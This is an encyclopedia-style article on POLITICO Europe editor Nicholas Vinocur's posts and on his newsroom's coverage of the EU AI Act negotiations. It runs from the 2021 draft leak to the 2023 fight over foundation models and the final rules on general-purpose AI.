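# Nicholas Vinocur and POLITICO Europe's coverage of the EU AI Act negotiations

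## Vinocur's posts at POLITICO Europe and the law his newsroom covered

Nicholas Vinocur is a Brussels journalist at POLITICO Europe, the European edition of the American political news organisation POLITICO. He headed its technology coverage, then edited POLITICO Pro, its paid news service for people who follow legislation professionally. In November 2022 he became editor-at-large, a senior writing post. His time as an editor overlapped with the early stages of the AI Act, the European Union's regulation on artificial intelligence, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021 and which entered into force in August 2024. POLITICO's reporters covered the law from the leak of a draft in 2021 to the closed-door talks of 2023, and Vinocur's connection with that coverage comes from the posts he held.

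No known article or newsletter item on the AI Act carries Vinocur's byline. This is less certain for newsletters, because since late 2022 he has written editions of Brussels Playbook, POLITICO Europe's daily newsletter on EU politics, and one of them could easily have included a paragraph on the law. His colleagues wrote the signed articles on the AI Act and made the judgements in them.

He has no known public statement on AI risk either. His only known remark on the law is a post on the social network Bluesky from 16 February 2025, just after the US vice-president, JD Vance, had attacked European tech regulation on a trip to Paris and Munich. Vinocur wrote that "Europe is stuck with its tech rules" and named four of them: the AI Act, the General Data Protection Regulation and two laws on online platforms, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. An unnamed author of one of these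 laws had admitted to him, or to someone he was citing, that they had become a major irritant, but thought that withdrawing them would be "suicide". According to the post, enforcement is unlikely and the rules might end up as *lettre morte*, a dead letter, but the wording doesn't make clear whether that forecast is Vinocur's own or his source's. The post is about pressure from Washington and contains no opinion on how dangerous AI is or how well the law deals with the danger.

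### The posts and their dates

Vinocur joined POLITICO from Thomson Reuters in April 2015, according to *Politico promotes Vinocur to editor at large* (Ahmed, 2022). The European edition launched that month, and he was one of its founding journalists, working as correspondent in France.

Vinocur later headed POLITICO's technology coverage in Europe, but his start date is unknown. His POLITICO staff biography, in a copy archived in June 2022, lists him as editor of POLITICO Pro, overseeing POLITICO Europe's policy output. It describes the technology job as a previous role in which he coordinated a team of journalists.

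Vinocur appears to have been promoted from the technology desk between October 2021 and April 2022. Talking Biz News, a site that reports on business journalism, carried an undated announcement by POLITICO Europe's editor-in-chief, Jamil Anderlini, of a new leadership team in which Vinocur "will become policy editor". Anderlini took office in October 2021, according to the Online Media Awards profile *Jamil Anderlini*, and he planned to phase in the changes over several months. By 21 April 2022 Vinocur had the title of Pro editor. The date range assumes that "policy editor" and "editor of POLITICO Pro" are the same job, as they appear to be.

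Vinocur probably ran the technology desk on 21 April 2021, when the Commission published its proposal, but these sources do not confirm it. His biography puts the technology job before the Pro job and mentions nothing in between, so he most likely still had the desk in the autumn of 2021. However, he may have taken it over only that summer, after both the leak and the proposal. Anderlini's announcement gave the current jobs of several other editors, but not his. According to a POLITICO Europe press page, the company announced in March 2022 that it had hired Aoife White as technology and competition editor. That fits a vacancy left by Vinocur's promotion, but it does not show when he first took the desk.

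His last day at Pro is also unknown. Ahmed's notice, dated 17 November 2022, describes him as "recently" Pro's editor and says he would cover major political and policy topics with colleagues in Brussels, around Europe and across the Atlantic, produce news and longer analysis, and write the Friday edition of Brussels Playbook. His Bluesky profile later listed Monday as his Playbook day. He had therefore left the Pro post before the decisive negotiations on the AI Act began in 2023, and an editor-at-large does not normally manage reporters. His new brief was wide enough to include the Act, but it is not known whether he worked on it that year, for instance by advising a colleague or passing on a tip.

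### What the two editing jobs involve

The head of a news desk assigns stories, hears from reporters what their sources have told them, reads drafts, asks for more reporting or revisions, and decides when a piece is ready. A reporter who obtained an unpublished draft law would normally take it to the desk head first. If Vinocur ran the technology desk in April 2021, he very likely worked on the stories about the proposal, but readers could not tell, because POLITICO's bylines name writers and not editors.

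The editor of Pro ranks a level higher. In June 2022, according to POLITICO Europe, Pro covered 12 areas, including technology, health care, energy and climate, and financial services, and the whole European newsroom had 100 journalists. An editor in charge of that much policy coverage sets priorities, moves people between teams and steps in on sensitive or difficult stories, but cannot read everything closely.

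There were also other editors between Vinocur and the technology reporters. White ran the technology and competition desk from 2022, and Laurens Cerulus was deputy technology editor in April of that year. In reports whose dates are unclear, Talking Biz News wrote that Kelsey Hayes had been appointed assistant technology editor for POLITICO Europe and that Steve Heuser had been appointed the company's first global technology editor, working with the teams on both continents. Vinocur's title therefore doesn't show whether he edited a particular AI Act article line by line or first read it on the website. Crediting him with the edit would require evidence about that article, such as an email or the reporter's recollection.

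The reporters are much easier to identify. Melissa Heikkilä, who wrote about the law in its early phase, came from The Economist, as Talking Biz News reported, and was on the technology team by March 2020. Gian Volpicelli, who covered it in 2023, after ChatGPT had upset the negotiators' plans, came from Wired. Roush (2022), in *Volpicelli hired by Politico to cover tech in Europe*, reported the hiring on 30 August 2022, less than three months before Vinocur became editor-at-large. Vinocur therefore oversaw Volpicelli as Pro editor only briefly, if at all, and had left that post before the 2023 articles.

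### Who reads POLITICO Pro

Pro is a separate product from the free website and has a different audience. On its June 2022 sales page, POLITICO offered subscribers exclusive stories before they reached general readers, along with a platform for tracking legislation, amendments, transcripts and press releases by keyword. The page quoted a customer who called Pro's events "the fuel for our advocacy engine". In its own promotional material, POLITICO Europe claimed more than 1,050 client organisations in 33 countries. Digiday, a trade publication on media and marketing, reported in 2018 that a large proportion of subscribers were lobbyists, trade organisation staff and government-affairs professionals. Subscriptions then started at about €7,000 a year.

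People who pay that much want to know what the latest draft contains, which government is blocking it and when the next meeting takes place, preferably before their competitors do. A service built for them has good reason to seek leaked texts and cover a law as a contest between named players, but less reason to explain at length what the law is for, since its readers already know. This doesn't make the reporting wrong, but it is one plausible reason for the choice of stories, much of which would have been the same under any editor.

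Qwoted, a service that connects reporters with experts, lists Vinocur among nine moderators, all POLITICO journalists, at the company's AI & Tech Summit in Brussels on 21 April 2022, a year to the day after the Commission proposed the AI Act. The speakers included Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, who led the European Parliament's work on the act, Kilian Gross, who headed the Commission's unit for AI policy, and campaigners from European Digital Rights and Access Now. The presenting partners were Google, IBM and Workday. All three had a commercial interest in the outcome. Workday's was quite direct, because it sells personnel software and the proposal put strict duties on AI used in hiring. The sponsorship was a business tie between POLITICO and companies its reporters were covering, though it is not evidence that anyone changed a news story.

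For the following year's summit, in April 2023, Qwoted lists Vinocur as editor-at-large, White as technology editor and Volpicelli as technology reporter. Google was again the presenting partner. The speakers included Carme Artigas, the Spanish secretary of state who would negotiate for the EU governments that December.

### The AI Act in outline

The Commission's proposal of 21 April 2021 regulated AI mainly by what people use it for. Kaminski and Selbst (2026), in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, trace this design to Europe's product safety regime, under which manufacturers must show that a product is safe before selling it. The proposal banned a few practices outright, such as public authorities scoring citizens on their social behaviour. It allowed high-risk systems, such as those used to screen job applicants, but their providers would have to manage risks, check the quality of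 the training data, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. People would have to be told when they were dealing with a chatbot or a deepfake. Most other uses faced no new obligations.

Three institutions make such a law. The Commission, the EU's executive, drafts it. The elected European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, each amend the draft and must approve the same final text. Each government in turn holds the Council presidency for six months, chairing the governments' meetings and negotiating for them. Spain held the presidency in late 2023.

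The Commission, Parliament and Council negotiate a common text in a trilogue, a series of closed-door talks. The Council had settled its position on the AI Act in December 2022, and the Parliament followed in June 2023. Trilogue negotiators work from a table with four columns, for the Commission's proposal, the Parliament's version, the Council's version and the compromise. Officials settle the easier lines, and politicians bargain over the rest. The running draft seldom becomes public except through a leak, so the public depended heavily on a few reporters with good sources. These included POLITICO's reporters and Luca Bertuzzi of the rival outlet Euractiv. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, interviewed him in the podcast episode *Luca Bertuzzi on the EU AI Act political deal and what's next* and credited him with opening a window into the talks.

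The last trilogue began on Wednesday 6 December 2023 and produced a political deal late on Friday 8 December. The length was unprecedented, according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Deal on the EU's AI Act*, and the result had been in real doubt. The law firm Bird & Bird noted that some of the contested issues had come up only in the preceding months. One was how to regulate foundation models, which developers train on broad data and can adapt to many tasks. The final law calls them general-purpose AI models.

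After the political deal, the Parliament adopted the AI Act on 13 March 2024, according to *The Frontiers of Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Lin, 2024), and the Council approved it in May. The law entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties were to start in stages, with the bans in February 2025, the rules for general-purpose AI models that August, and most rules for high-risk systems in August 2026.

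That last date changed on 7 May 2026, when the Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement to amend the law in response to a Commission package known as the Digital Omnibus, according to DLA Piper's *EU bodies reach provisional agreement on AI Act* (2026). The agreement delayed the rules for high-risk systems by 16 months, and critics accused the EU of giving in to pressure from large technology companies, according to The Brussels Times' *EU agrees to water-down AI rules but bans deepfake nude apps*.

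## Reports on the draft law, from the 2021 leak to ChatGPT

*EU eyes strict rules for artificial intelligence* (Heikkilä, 2021) described a draft of the AI Act that POLITICO had obtained a week before the Commission planned to publish its proposal. The article appeared on 14 April 2021, when Vinocur probably ran the technology desk.

### The leaked draft

Heikkilä reported that the Commission would ban some uses of AI and keep other systems out of the EU unless they met its standards. Companies that didn't comply would risk fines of up to €20 million or 4% of turnover. Her examples of high-risk systems, which were already in use in Europe, were algorithms that scan CVs, assess creditworthiness, help judges, or handle applications for benefits, visas and asylum. The Commission would welcome AI that streamlined manufacturing, modelled the climate or made the energy grid more efficient.

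The article presented the plan as a balance between preventing harm and helping the economy, and placed the EU between the United States, which left tech companies to their own devices, and China, which used AI for surveillance. This was the EU's own account of its policy, as Heikkilä signalled by writing that the EU was "keen to highlight its unique approach". Digital rights campaigners who read the same draft were more worried about the state. According to Science|Business' *EU considers sweeping new AI rules, with fines if companies don’t comply* (2021), public authorities could still use mass surveillance and social scoring to safeguard public security. Sarah Chander of the campaign group EDRi told Tech Monitor that, with such an exemption, the draft's prohibitions were "not really bans". A civil liberties lawyer would probably have put the exemption near the top of the story, while a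 company selling recruitment software would have looked first for the fines and the high-risk list.

Verdict credited POLITICO with breaking the news, but other newsrooms soon had the draft. Bloomberg published the text, according to Biometric Update's *Draft EU rules would keep remote biometric identification under government thumb*, and Euractiv had covered it by 15 April. Lawyers could therefore read the draft, and their summaries agree with Heikkilä's main points, though her wording was less precise than the draft's in two places.

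Heikkilä wrote that the Commission would ban certain uses of "high-risk" systems, but the draft treated banned practices and high-risk systems as separate categories, as Hogan Lovells' *AI & Algorithms (Part 2)* (2021) explained. Other outlets confused the two further. TechSpot's *EU planning to ban AI used in mass surveillance and social credit*, which relied on POLITICO's leak, reported that the Commission wanted to ban "high risk" systems if they failed certain criteria.

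Hogan Lovells found that the leaked draft's 4% ceiling on fines covered only banned practices and false information given to the bodies that certify AI systems. Member states would generally set the remaining penalties. A&O Shearman's *Key provisions of the Draft AI Regulation* sets out the three-step scale of fines that replaced this in the proposal of 21 April.

| Breach | Leaked draft | Proposal of 21 April 2021 |
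|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | €20 million or 4% of turnover | €30 million or 6% |
| Poor data governance in a high-risk system | Member states decide | €30 million or 6% |
| Other requirements | Member states decide | €20 million or 4% |
| False information to certifying bodies | €20 million or 4% | €10 million or 2% |

The top fine rose by half, while the fine for false information fell. Only the published proposal set 4% as the EU-wide ceiling for most breaches, so Heikkilä's general sentence about companies that don't comply fits that proposal better than the draft she was describing.

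The bans changed as well. The proposal dropped the draft's ban on indiscriminate surveillance of whole populations. The draft had classed facial recognition and other remote biometric identification in public places as high-risk and required prior authorisation. The proposal banned the police from using it in real time, except for purposes such as finding missing children. The draft had also banned systems that manipulated people into acting or deciding to their detriment, a test that a policy adviser at the rights group Access Now considered difficult to apply. The proposal limited that ban to cases of physical or psychological harm involving either subliminal techniques or the exploitation of people made vulnerable by age or disability.

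Tech Monitor reported that the leaked draft dated from January, so the Commission may have made some of the changes long before POLITICO reported on the older text. A leak of this kind is good evidence of what officials had written at one point, but not of what they'll publish. It also seldom reveals who passed the document on or why. Virginia Dignum, a professor of AI at Umeå University, called leaking a "political tool" and said one reason for it is to gauge reactions.

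After the leak, 62 members of the European Parliament (MEPs) called on the Commission to ban all biometric mass surveillance, according to EDRi's *New AI law proposal calls out harms of biometric mass surveillance* (2021). The partial ban on police use followed within days. The order of events is the only evidence that the leak led to the ban, and the Commission may have settled the point before 14 April. EDRi thought the ban too narrow because it left out private companies, other government authorities and searches of recorded footage.

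### ChatGPT and the high-risk list

Sorting AI systems by their intended use worked for a tool that screens job applicants, but less well for ChatGPT, the chatbot the American company OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. Helberger and Diakopoulos (2023), in *ChatGPT and the AI Act*, pointed out that the same system could write a poem, grade a school essay or judge a résumé. Only some of those uses were high-risk, and the provider hadn't chosen any one of them as the intended use.

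Gian Volpicelli's article for POLITICO, "ChatGPT broke the EU plan to regulate AI", appeared in March 2023. According to The European Conservative's summary, the law could not cope with the chatbot and seemed outdated before it had passed. The article cited a dispute in the Parliament over a proposal by its two lead negotiators, or rapporteurs, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache. They wanted to add AI systems that generate complex texts without human oversight to the high-risk list, according to Bird & Bird's *Artificial intelligence*. IAPP's *EU Parliament considers compromise amendments to AI Act*, summarising a Euractiv report, described the proposal as covering text that readers could mistake for a human's.

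Centre-right MEPs objected. They had been uneasy about the rapporteurs' plans since before ChatGPT existed. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, Tudorache/Benifei report extends list of systems qualified as high risk* recorded that when Benifei and Tudorache presented their draft report in 2022, Axel Voss, a German member of the centre-right European People's Party, warned against hindering the development of AI. The new idea was easier to criticise because it classified a system by its output, whatever the use. A program that drafted product descriptions could have ended up with the same duties as one that ranked job applicants.

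By 26 April 2023 the rapporteurs had deleted the entry, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023). The committee vote planned for that day had already been postponed. Agence Europe's *AI Act, emergence of new artificial intelligence systems such as ChatGPT* attributed the delay to new AI systems, which had led MEPs to reconsider their plans.

Other news outlets reported much the same as Volpicelli. On 22 March 2023, AFP published a report headlined *ChatGPT shakes up European Union's plans to regulate artificial intelligence*. Reuters reported, in an article carried by Daily Sabah, that long debates over risk levels had left little room for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. In the same article, Benifei complained about having to talk to some 20 MEPs every time. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter later wrote in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European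 Union AI Act* (2024) that the popularity of ChatGPT and similar systems had caught EU legislators unprepared.

### What the governments had already written

The Council's documents make the headline harder to defend. The Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), a note from the French presidency dated 13 May 2022, set out duties for providers of "general purpose AI systems". It defined these as systems that perform generally applicable functions, such as question answering, translation, and audio and video generation. ChatGPT, released six months later, would easily fit that definition.

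Under the French text, a provider whose general-purpose system might be put to a high-risk use had to manage risks, check its training data, keep technical documentation, and meet standards of accuracy and cybersecurity. It also had to give companies that built high-risk products on the system the information they needed to comply. The text made two large exceptions, one for small and medium-sized companies and one for any provider that excluded high-risk uses in its instructions, provided it did so in good faith and had no sufficient reason to expect misuse.

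This reversed an earlier Council draft, which the same note deleted. Under that draft, a general-purpose system did not fall under the law merely because it was put on the market. A company that put the system to a regulated use became the legal provider and took on the duties, while the original developer had none.

The Czech presidency, which took over in July 2022, kept the French structure but postponed its effects. In the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), the duties would apply only once the Commission had adopted an implementing act, a set of detailed rules made under the member states' supervision. The Commission would have up to 18 months after the law entered into force to adopt it. EU ambassadors unanimously agreed on the text on 18 November 2022, twelve days before the release of ChatGPT. Its definition of AI already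 mentioned "generative AI systems". Ministers adopted the text on 6 December, after ChatGPT's release, but the general-purpose provisions had not changed since late September, according to Open Future's *The Council adopts common position on the AI Act*.

The governments had seen the problem, but Bitkom (2022), the German digital industry association, objected that they had left the Commission to decide the central question of what providers must do. Bitkom represents companies that would have to comply, but its objection was reasonable, since nobody could yet know how the requirements would apply to a chatbot. The duties also applied only to systems with a possible high-risk use, so a provider that credibly ruled out such uses would have escaped them, even if millions of people used its system for everything else.

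### Uuk's reply to the ChatGPT story

Uuk (2026) calls the account that ChatGPT blindsided the EU a good story, but "incomplete", in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*. Risto Uuk heads European policy and research at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. His July 2026 essay answers critics of the EU in general and does not name POLITICO or Volpicelli, though its title comes close to contradicting Volpicelli's headline.

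Uuk accepts that the Commission's proposal had a gap, but argues that people spotted it early. The institute and others raised it in the public consultation of August 2021. The Slovenian presidency suggested that November that general-purpose AI might need separate treatment, France developed the idea in 2022, and the governments had agreed on some obligations by the end of that year. Uuk says ChatGPT made a known problem "politically impossible to ignore". The institutions then revised the law while still negotiating it, which Uuk counts as a success of the process.

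Uuk helped to shape the rules and has an obvious interest in their reputation, but the Council's papers support the chronology from May 2022 onwards. They give a less favourable picture of the earlier period, because the version that France deleted did treat general-purpose systems separately, but mainly by exempting their developers. The essay also says little about how much the governments had left open in December 2022.

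Uuk and Volpicelli disagree less than their titles suggest. Uuk concedes that the urgency ChatGPT created shaped the Parliament's position, and Volpicelli found the dispute over chatbots in the Parliament, which was still working on a possible text for general-purpose AI at the start of 2023. The phrase "the EU plan" in Volpicelli's headline is too broad, since the governments had their own plan, though a thin one. The headline is reasonably accurate about the Commission's original design and the rapporteurs' timetable.

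### The Parliament's rules for foundation models

The strongest evidence for Volpicelli's argument came after the article. On 11 May 2023 the Parliament's two lead committees agreed on a text with a new category, the foundation model. They defined it as an AI model "trained on broad data at scale", designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* (2023) called this perhaps the most significant change from the Commission's and the Council's drafts.

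Providers would have to show that they had identified and reduced foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, before and throughout development. They would also have to examine their data for bias, reach appropriate levels of performance and cybersecurity, meet sustainability standards, and register the model in an EU database before release. Providers of models used in generative AI would have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training. Parliament also raised the maximum fine to €40 million or 7% of turnover, according to Sidley's *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023).

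The full Parliament approved its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. In *Europe’s A.I. Act enters the final stretch*, published in Fortune that day, Meyer (2023) wrote that the rise of generative AI had forced lawmakers to "scramble to modernize" the bill.

These duties went further than the governments' text. According to an official comparison by the Council of the EU, the governments wanted to regulate general-purpose systems that might serve high-risk uses, and to let the Commission adjust the requirements later. The Parliament wanted to regulate the underlying model before anyone built it into a system, and wrote the requirements into the law itself. Under its version, the developer of a foundation model would have to reduce the model's risks and document it even if no high-risk use was expected. In such cases the 2021 proposal and the Council's text required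 little more than transparency, for instance about chatbots and deepfakes. Negotiators had to reconcile the two designs in the trilogue, and a joint paper from France, Germany and Italy that autumn made this harder.

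## Reports on the closed-door fight over foundation models

In October 2023 the trilogue negotiators were discussing a compromise that would have sorted foundation models into tiers, with light duties for most and strict ones for the most powerful. According to *Byte by byte* (2023) by Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates corporate lobbying in Brussels, the top tier covered models that went beyond the state of the art and whose abilities researchers might not yet fully understand. Independent auditors might have to check these models regularly, and developers might need a strong plan for reducing risks. The group cited an estimate that about ten companies would fall into this tier, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon.

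Reporters disagreed about whose idea the approach was. TIME's *E.U.'s AI Regulation Could Be Softened After Pushback From Biggest Members* credited the Commission, citing a Parliament official, while Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* credited the Spanish presidency. Spain certainly developed it. Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023) reports that on 7 November Spain proposed that the Commission alone should enforce certain duties for foundation models, with the power to demand access to a model. For "high-impact" models, the Commission would have to use adversarial evaluations, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

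### The breakdown of 10 November

Three days later, on Friday 10 November, a technical meeting collapsed after large EU countries asked to retract the planned approach, Bertuzzi reported for Euractiv in *EU's AI Act negotiations hit the brakes over foundation models*. According to Table.Media, Parliament's representatives walked out together because the Spanish presidency had no clear negotiating mandate. The two accounts are compatible, since Spain could offer only what enough governments would support.

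Tech Policy Press instead dated the setback to 9 November and placed it in a meeting of the Council's telecommunications working party, which the Parliament's representatives reportedly ended two hours early. This account seems to merge two meetings, because the Parliament has no seat in a Council working party. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, also remembered the walkout happening on the Friday. He was one of the few participants to speak on the record, and told IAPP that when he left the room he would have given the law "maybe 0% or 10% chance" of passing.

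### The three governments' paper

On Saturday 18 November, France, Germany and Italy circulated *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), a non-paper, or informal document setting out their position. They said they had welcomed the Commission's proposal from the beginning and still wanted a comprehensive law, but they objected to extending it from the uses of AI to the technology itself. They wrote: "The inherent risks lie in the application of AI systems". On this view, a model that can write recipes and rank job applicants becomes risky when an employer uses it to rank applicants, which the high-risk rules already covered. The governments also feared that unnecessary administrative burdens would hold European companies back in global competition.

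The governments opposed "un-tested norms" for foundation models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Every developer would have to publish a model card, a document explaining how a model works, its capabilities and its limits. Examples of its contents, drawn from industry practice, included the number of parameters, the intended use, the results of studies on bias, and red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. A governance body could draft guidelines and check the cards. Companies could report a developer that broke the code, and the authority would publish suspected violations.

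There would be no sanctions at first. If developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules during an observation period and didn't correct the problem, the EU could create penalties after an impact assessment. "Mandatory" therefore mainly meant that developers had to publish the card, and at first the only consequence of not doing so would be bad publicity. The three governments also rejected a two-tier approach, without giving a reason. Tiers could have spared smaller European developers the strict duties, but Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany presumably hoped to build models that would reach the top tier.

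Critics argued that some risks arise before a model is used. TIME cited a report by the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, which more than 50 experts and institutions had signed. A developer may violate people's privacy while collecting training data, and a rule about applications comes too late to prevent that. The governments pointed out in their joint paper that the General Data Protection Regulation already applied, which partly answers this objection. But data protection law doesn't cover every defect in a model, and a small company that builds a product on someone else's model can seldom inspect or repair that model.

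The campaign group Control AI emphasized this second problem. Euronews (2023) reported on a YouGov poll for the group a week before the last trilogue. More than 80% of 1,000 respondents in France, Germany, Italy and Spain wanted the companies that create AI models to be legally liable for damage, rather than the smaller businesses that distribute or deploy them. But campaigners commissioned the poll, and a question about liability is easier to agree with than a particular set of rules.

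According to Digital Watch, the Parliament would accept codes of practice only as a complement to transparency requirements for all foundation models. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators, had said on 15 November that leaving the matter to a future AI body and to implementing acts might break the deadlock, "but delegating is not the desired scenario". Voss, a conservative who was usually wary of burdening industry, had opposed putting systems like ChatGPT on the high-risk list, but he too wrote on X that the Parliament could not accept the three governments' proposal.

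In *EU* (2023), a statement on the three governments' position, Amnesty International called innovation versus regulation a "false dichotomy" that tech companies had promoted for years to evade accountability. It urged governments not to give in to industry claims that the law would curb innovation.

### "Power grab" and "declaration of war"

POLITICO described the three governments' move as a "power grab" that could end progress on the AI Act, according to GZERO Media's *EU AI regulation efforts hit a snag*. GZERO did not give the headline of POLITICO's report or name the reporter. Gian Volpicelli was covering the law for POLITICO and may well have written the report. No known Brussels Playbook item by Vinocur deals with the dispute.

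POLITICO may not be the original source of the episode's most dramatic quotation, "This is a declaration of war". GZERO wrote that a member of the European Parliament had said it to POLITICO. Euractiv (2023) printed the same sentence on 19 November and attributed it to a parliament official who had spoken to Euractiv on condition of anonymity. Euronews later relayed it, via Control AI, as an anonymous official's remark, together with a comparison to a climate law that excludes oil companies. The speaker's role matters because, of the two, only a member can vote against a deal.

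One person may have used the phrase with both newsrooms, or POLITICO may have had its own source. But Euractiv's own text is better evidence than GZERO's summary, which is inaccurate elsewhere. The summary dates the Parliament's approval of the law to May 2023, when only the lead committees had voted, and confuses the Council of the EU with the Council of Europe, a separate human rights organisation.

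It is also unclear who obtained the joint paper first. Don't Spy EU, a campaign site, credited POLITICO with the leak, but Euractiv, Reuters and TIME all reported that they had seen the document. Their accounts of its contents agree with the text, though the three outlets interpreted it differently.

Agence Europe called the paper a U-turn and wrote that a compromise seemed to be receding "for the time being". It quoted Benifei and listed the next meetings. TIME predicted that the rules would be weaker and spent much of its article on the companies that stood to gain. Its reporters had the document, accounts from two officials who had attended a meeting on 21 November, and emailed statements from the German and French representations in Brussels. The German spokesperson said that regulating foundation models "too much too early" would inhibit innovation. Fortune (2023) reported that the three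 countries had thrown "the whole thing into disarray".

Reuters saw the paper differently. Its report, published by Euronews as *EU AI Act* (2023), said the agreement among the three governments was expected to speed up the negotiations. This was plausible, since Spain could hardly bargain with the Parliament until it knew what the largest countries wanted. In the short run, however, the pessimists were right. Table.Media reported that the Parliament's negotiators cancelled an internal meeting on 20 November, and Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock* reported that a technical meeting on 27 November ended without progress on foundation models.

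"Power grab" is a poor description of what the governments did, because the Council has to approve the law and its members may refuse to support a text. GZERO quoted Nick Reiners, an analyst at Eurasia Group, as saying that the three countries could form a blocking minority. They had almost half the EU's population, well above the 35% required, but they also needed a fourth government to block the deal under the normal voting rules.

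The phrase is more convincing as a complaint about timing. In 2022 all the governments had agreed on duties for general-purpose systems, in a text that France had largely designed. Now, less than three weeks before the planned final meeting, three of them wanted to replace binding rules with codes. They had given some warning, however, as Agence Europe noted that they had distanced themselves from the Spanish approach in the preceding weeks. In October the German chancellor, Olaf Scholz, had said that France and Germany did not want to affect the development of models in Europe. At the British AI summit in early November, the French finance minister, Bruno Le Maire, had said that "before regulating, we must innovate".

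POLITICO's warning that the bill might die was reasonable. Zenner had rated its chances of passing even lower after the walkout, and European elections were due in June 2024. TIME reported a milder risk, that a missed deadline in February could delay the law until early 2025.

### The companies behind the dispute

Cédric O, President Emmanuel Macron's former secretary of state for the digital economy, advocated for Mistral. TIME reported that he part-owned and advised the company, and that he and its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, sat on a committee advising the French government on generative AI. In June 2023 O helped organise an open letter in which more than 150 executives warned that the Parliament's text regulated foundation models too heavily. In October he said the law could "kill" Mistral.

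The German economy minister, Robert Habeck, supported Aleph Alpha and appeared at the press conference where the company announced that it had raised $500 million. He had warned that very large companies could comply with an overly strict law while smaller ones like Aleph Alpha might struggle.

Both companies stated their positions publicly. Mensch told TIME that regulation should target "applications, not infrastructure", and that in Europe this was the only way to prevent "US regulatory capture", meaning rules that end up protecting the large American firms. He wrote that he was happy regulators were now realising it. Aleph Alpha's founder, Jonas Andrulis, said at an event with Habeck that he would regulate uses, "but foundational technology not at all". The company told TIME that it had advised lawmakers on the technical capabilities of language models. The governments' paper makes much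 the same argument, so it is plausible that the companies influenced it, but ministers who wanted a domestic AI industry had their own reasons to adopt it. Macron also lobbied openly for exemptions for open-source developers such as Mistral, according to *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024).

Corporate Europe Observatory focused on the American companies. It counted 97 meetings on AI between senior Commission officials and outside groups in 2023: 84 with industry and trade associations, 12 with civil society and one with academics or research institutes. Members of the Parliament had registered 277 meetings on AI by 12 October, two-thirds of them with industry. The counts are good evidence of access but don't show what anyone said or whether it changed a vote.

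The observatory's documents are more informative. It used freedom of information requests to the Swedish government to obtain papers that Google, Microsoft and Meta had sent to member states. Microsoft asked negotiators to remove references to independent experts and to exempt models that companies do not place on the market. All three opposed disclosing copyrighted training material, which Google called "unnecessary and difficult to implement". Meta supplied a 134-page table in the trilogue's four-column format, with "Meta's suggestion" in the column where negotiators put the compromise.

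The companies disagreed about tiered rules. In a paper dated 13 October, Microsoft proposed regulating only the most capable models, and a couple of days later Google urged negotiators to reject a special tier for them. Because the press did not report the tiered approach until 17 October, the observatory concluded that Microsoft had inside knowledge of the talks. That is possible, even likely, but the paper alone doesn't prove it, because the general idea was already in circulation. In early September, Google had proposed that the rules cover only the most capable foundation models, and then only in high-risk uses.

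The observatory cited POLITICO for one part of this story, a US government non-paper with "suggested edits" that reached European policymakers in August 2023. The US government recommended that the experts checking foundation models be "sufficiently" rather than fully independent, which was close to what the American companies wanted. In November, companies including Apple, Ericsson, Google and SAP signed a letter supporting the three governments' proposal, according to GZERO.

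Critics were divided over whom to blame. Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023) focused on the large technology firms, while TIME gave more weight to the European start-ups. The two groups overlapped somewhat. Mistral's founders had worked at Google and Meta, and Eric Schmidt, Google's former head, was a major investor.

### What each side gave up

The Commission had proposed a compromise on 19 November. Technology's Legal Edge (2023) reported that the text used the term "general-purpose AI models". The proposal kept two tiers, but the most powerful models would face only an additional non-binding code of conduct. The two officials who spoke to TIME expected the negotiations to centre on this proposal. The three governments would have won most of what they wanted if the final law had followed it.

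The last trilogue, from 6 to 8 December, produced binding rules instead. Foundation models were not the only issue that could have prevented a deal. By the closing hours of the first long session, Bertuzzi was reporting "strong disagreement" over law enforcement, according to IAPP, and France was leading a push for a broad national security exemption.

The final law requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to keep technical documentation, give instructions to companies that build on the model, comply with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024) notes that free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation and instruction requirements unless they pose a systemic risk. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate and reduce that risk and report serious incidents.

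The law presumes such a risk when training a model took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A provider can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold. GPT-4 and similar models already qualified, according to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), while Mistral's first models were far below the threshold.

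| | Parliament, June 2023 | Three governments, November 2023 | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | Reduce risks, check data, document and register the model | Publish a model card | Documentation, copyright and training summary |
| Most powerful models | No separate tier | No separate tier | Evaluate and reduce systemic risk, report incidents |
| Codes | Complement to binding rules | Main instrument | One way to show compliance |
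| Penalties | Fines | None at first | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |

The three governments gave way on the main point. They had opposed binding duties, a two-tier approach and immediate provision for fines, and the law contains all three. In return, they got an exemption that helps companies releasing their models openly, and lighter duties for most developers. Some of those duties resemble an expanded model card. The Parliament kept binding rules and the copyright summary but lost registration in an EU database and the general duty to reduce risks before releasing any foundation model. The law also omits the compulsory outside audits that were under discussion in October and that companies had lobbied against.

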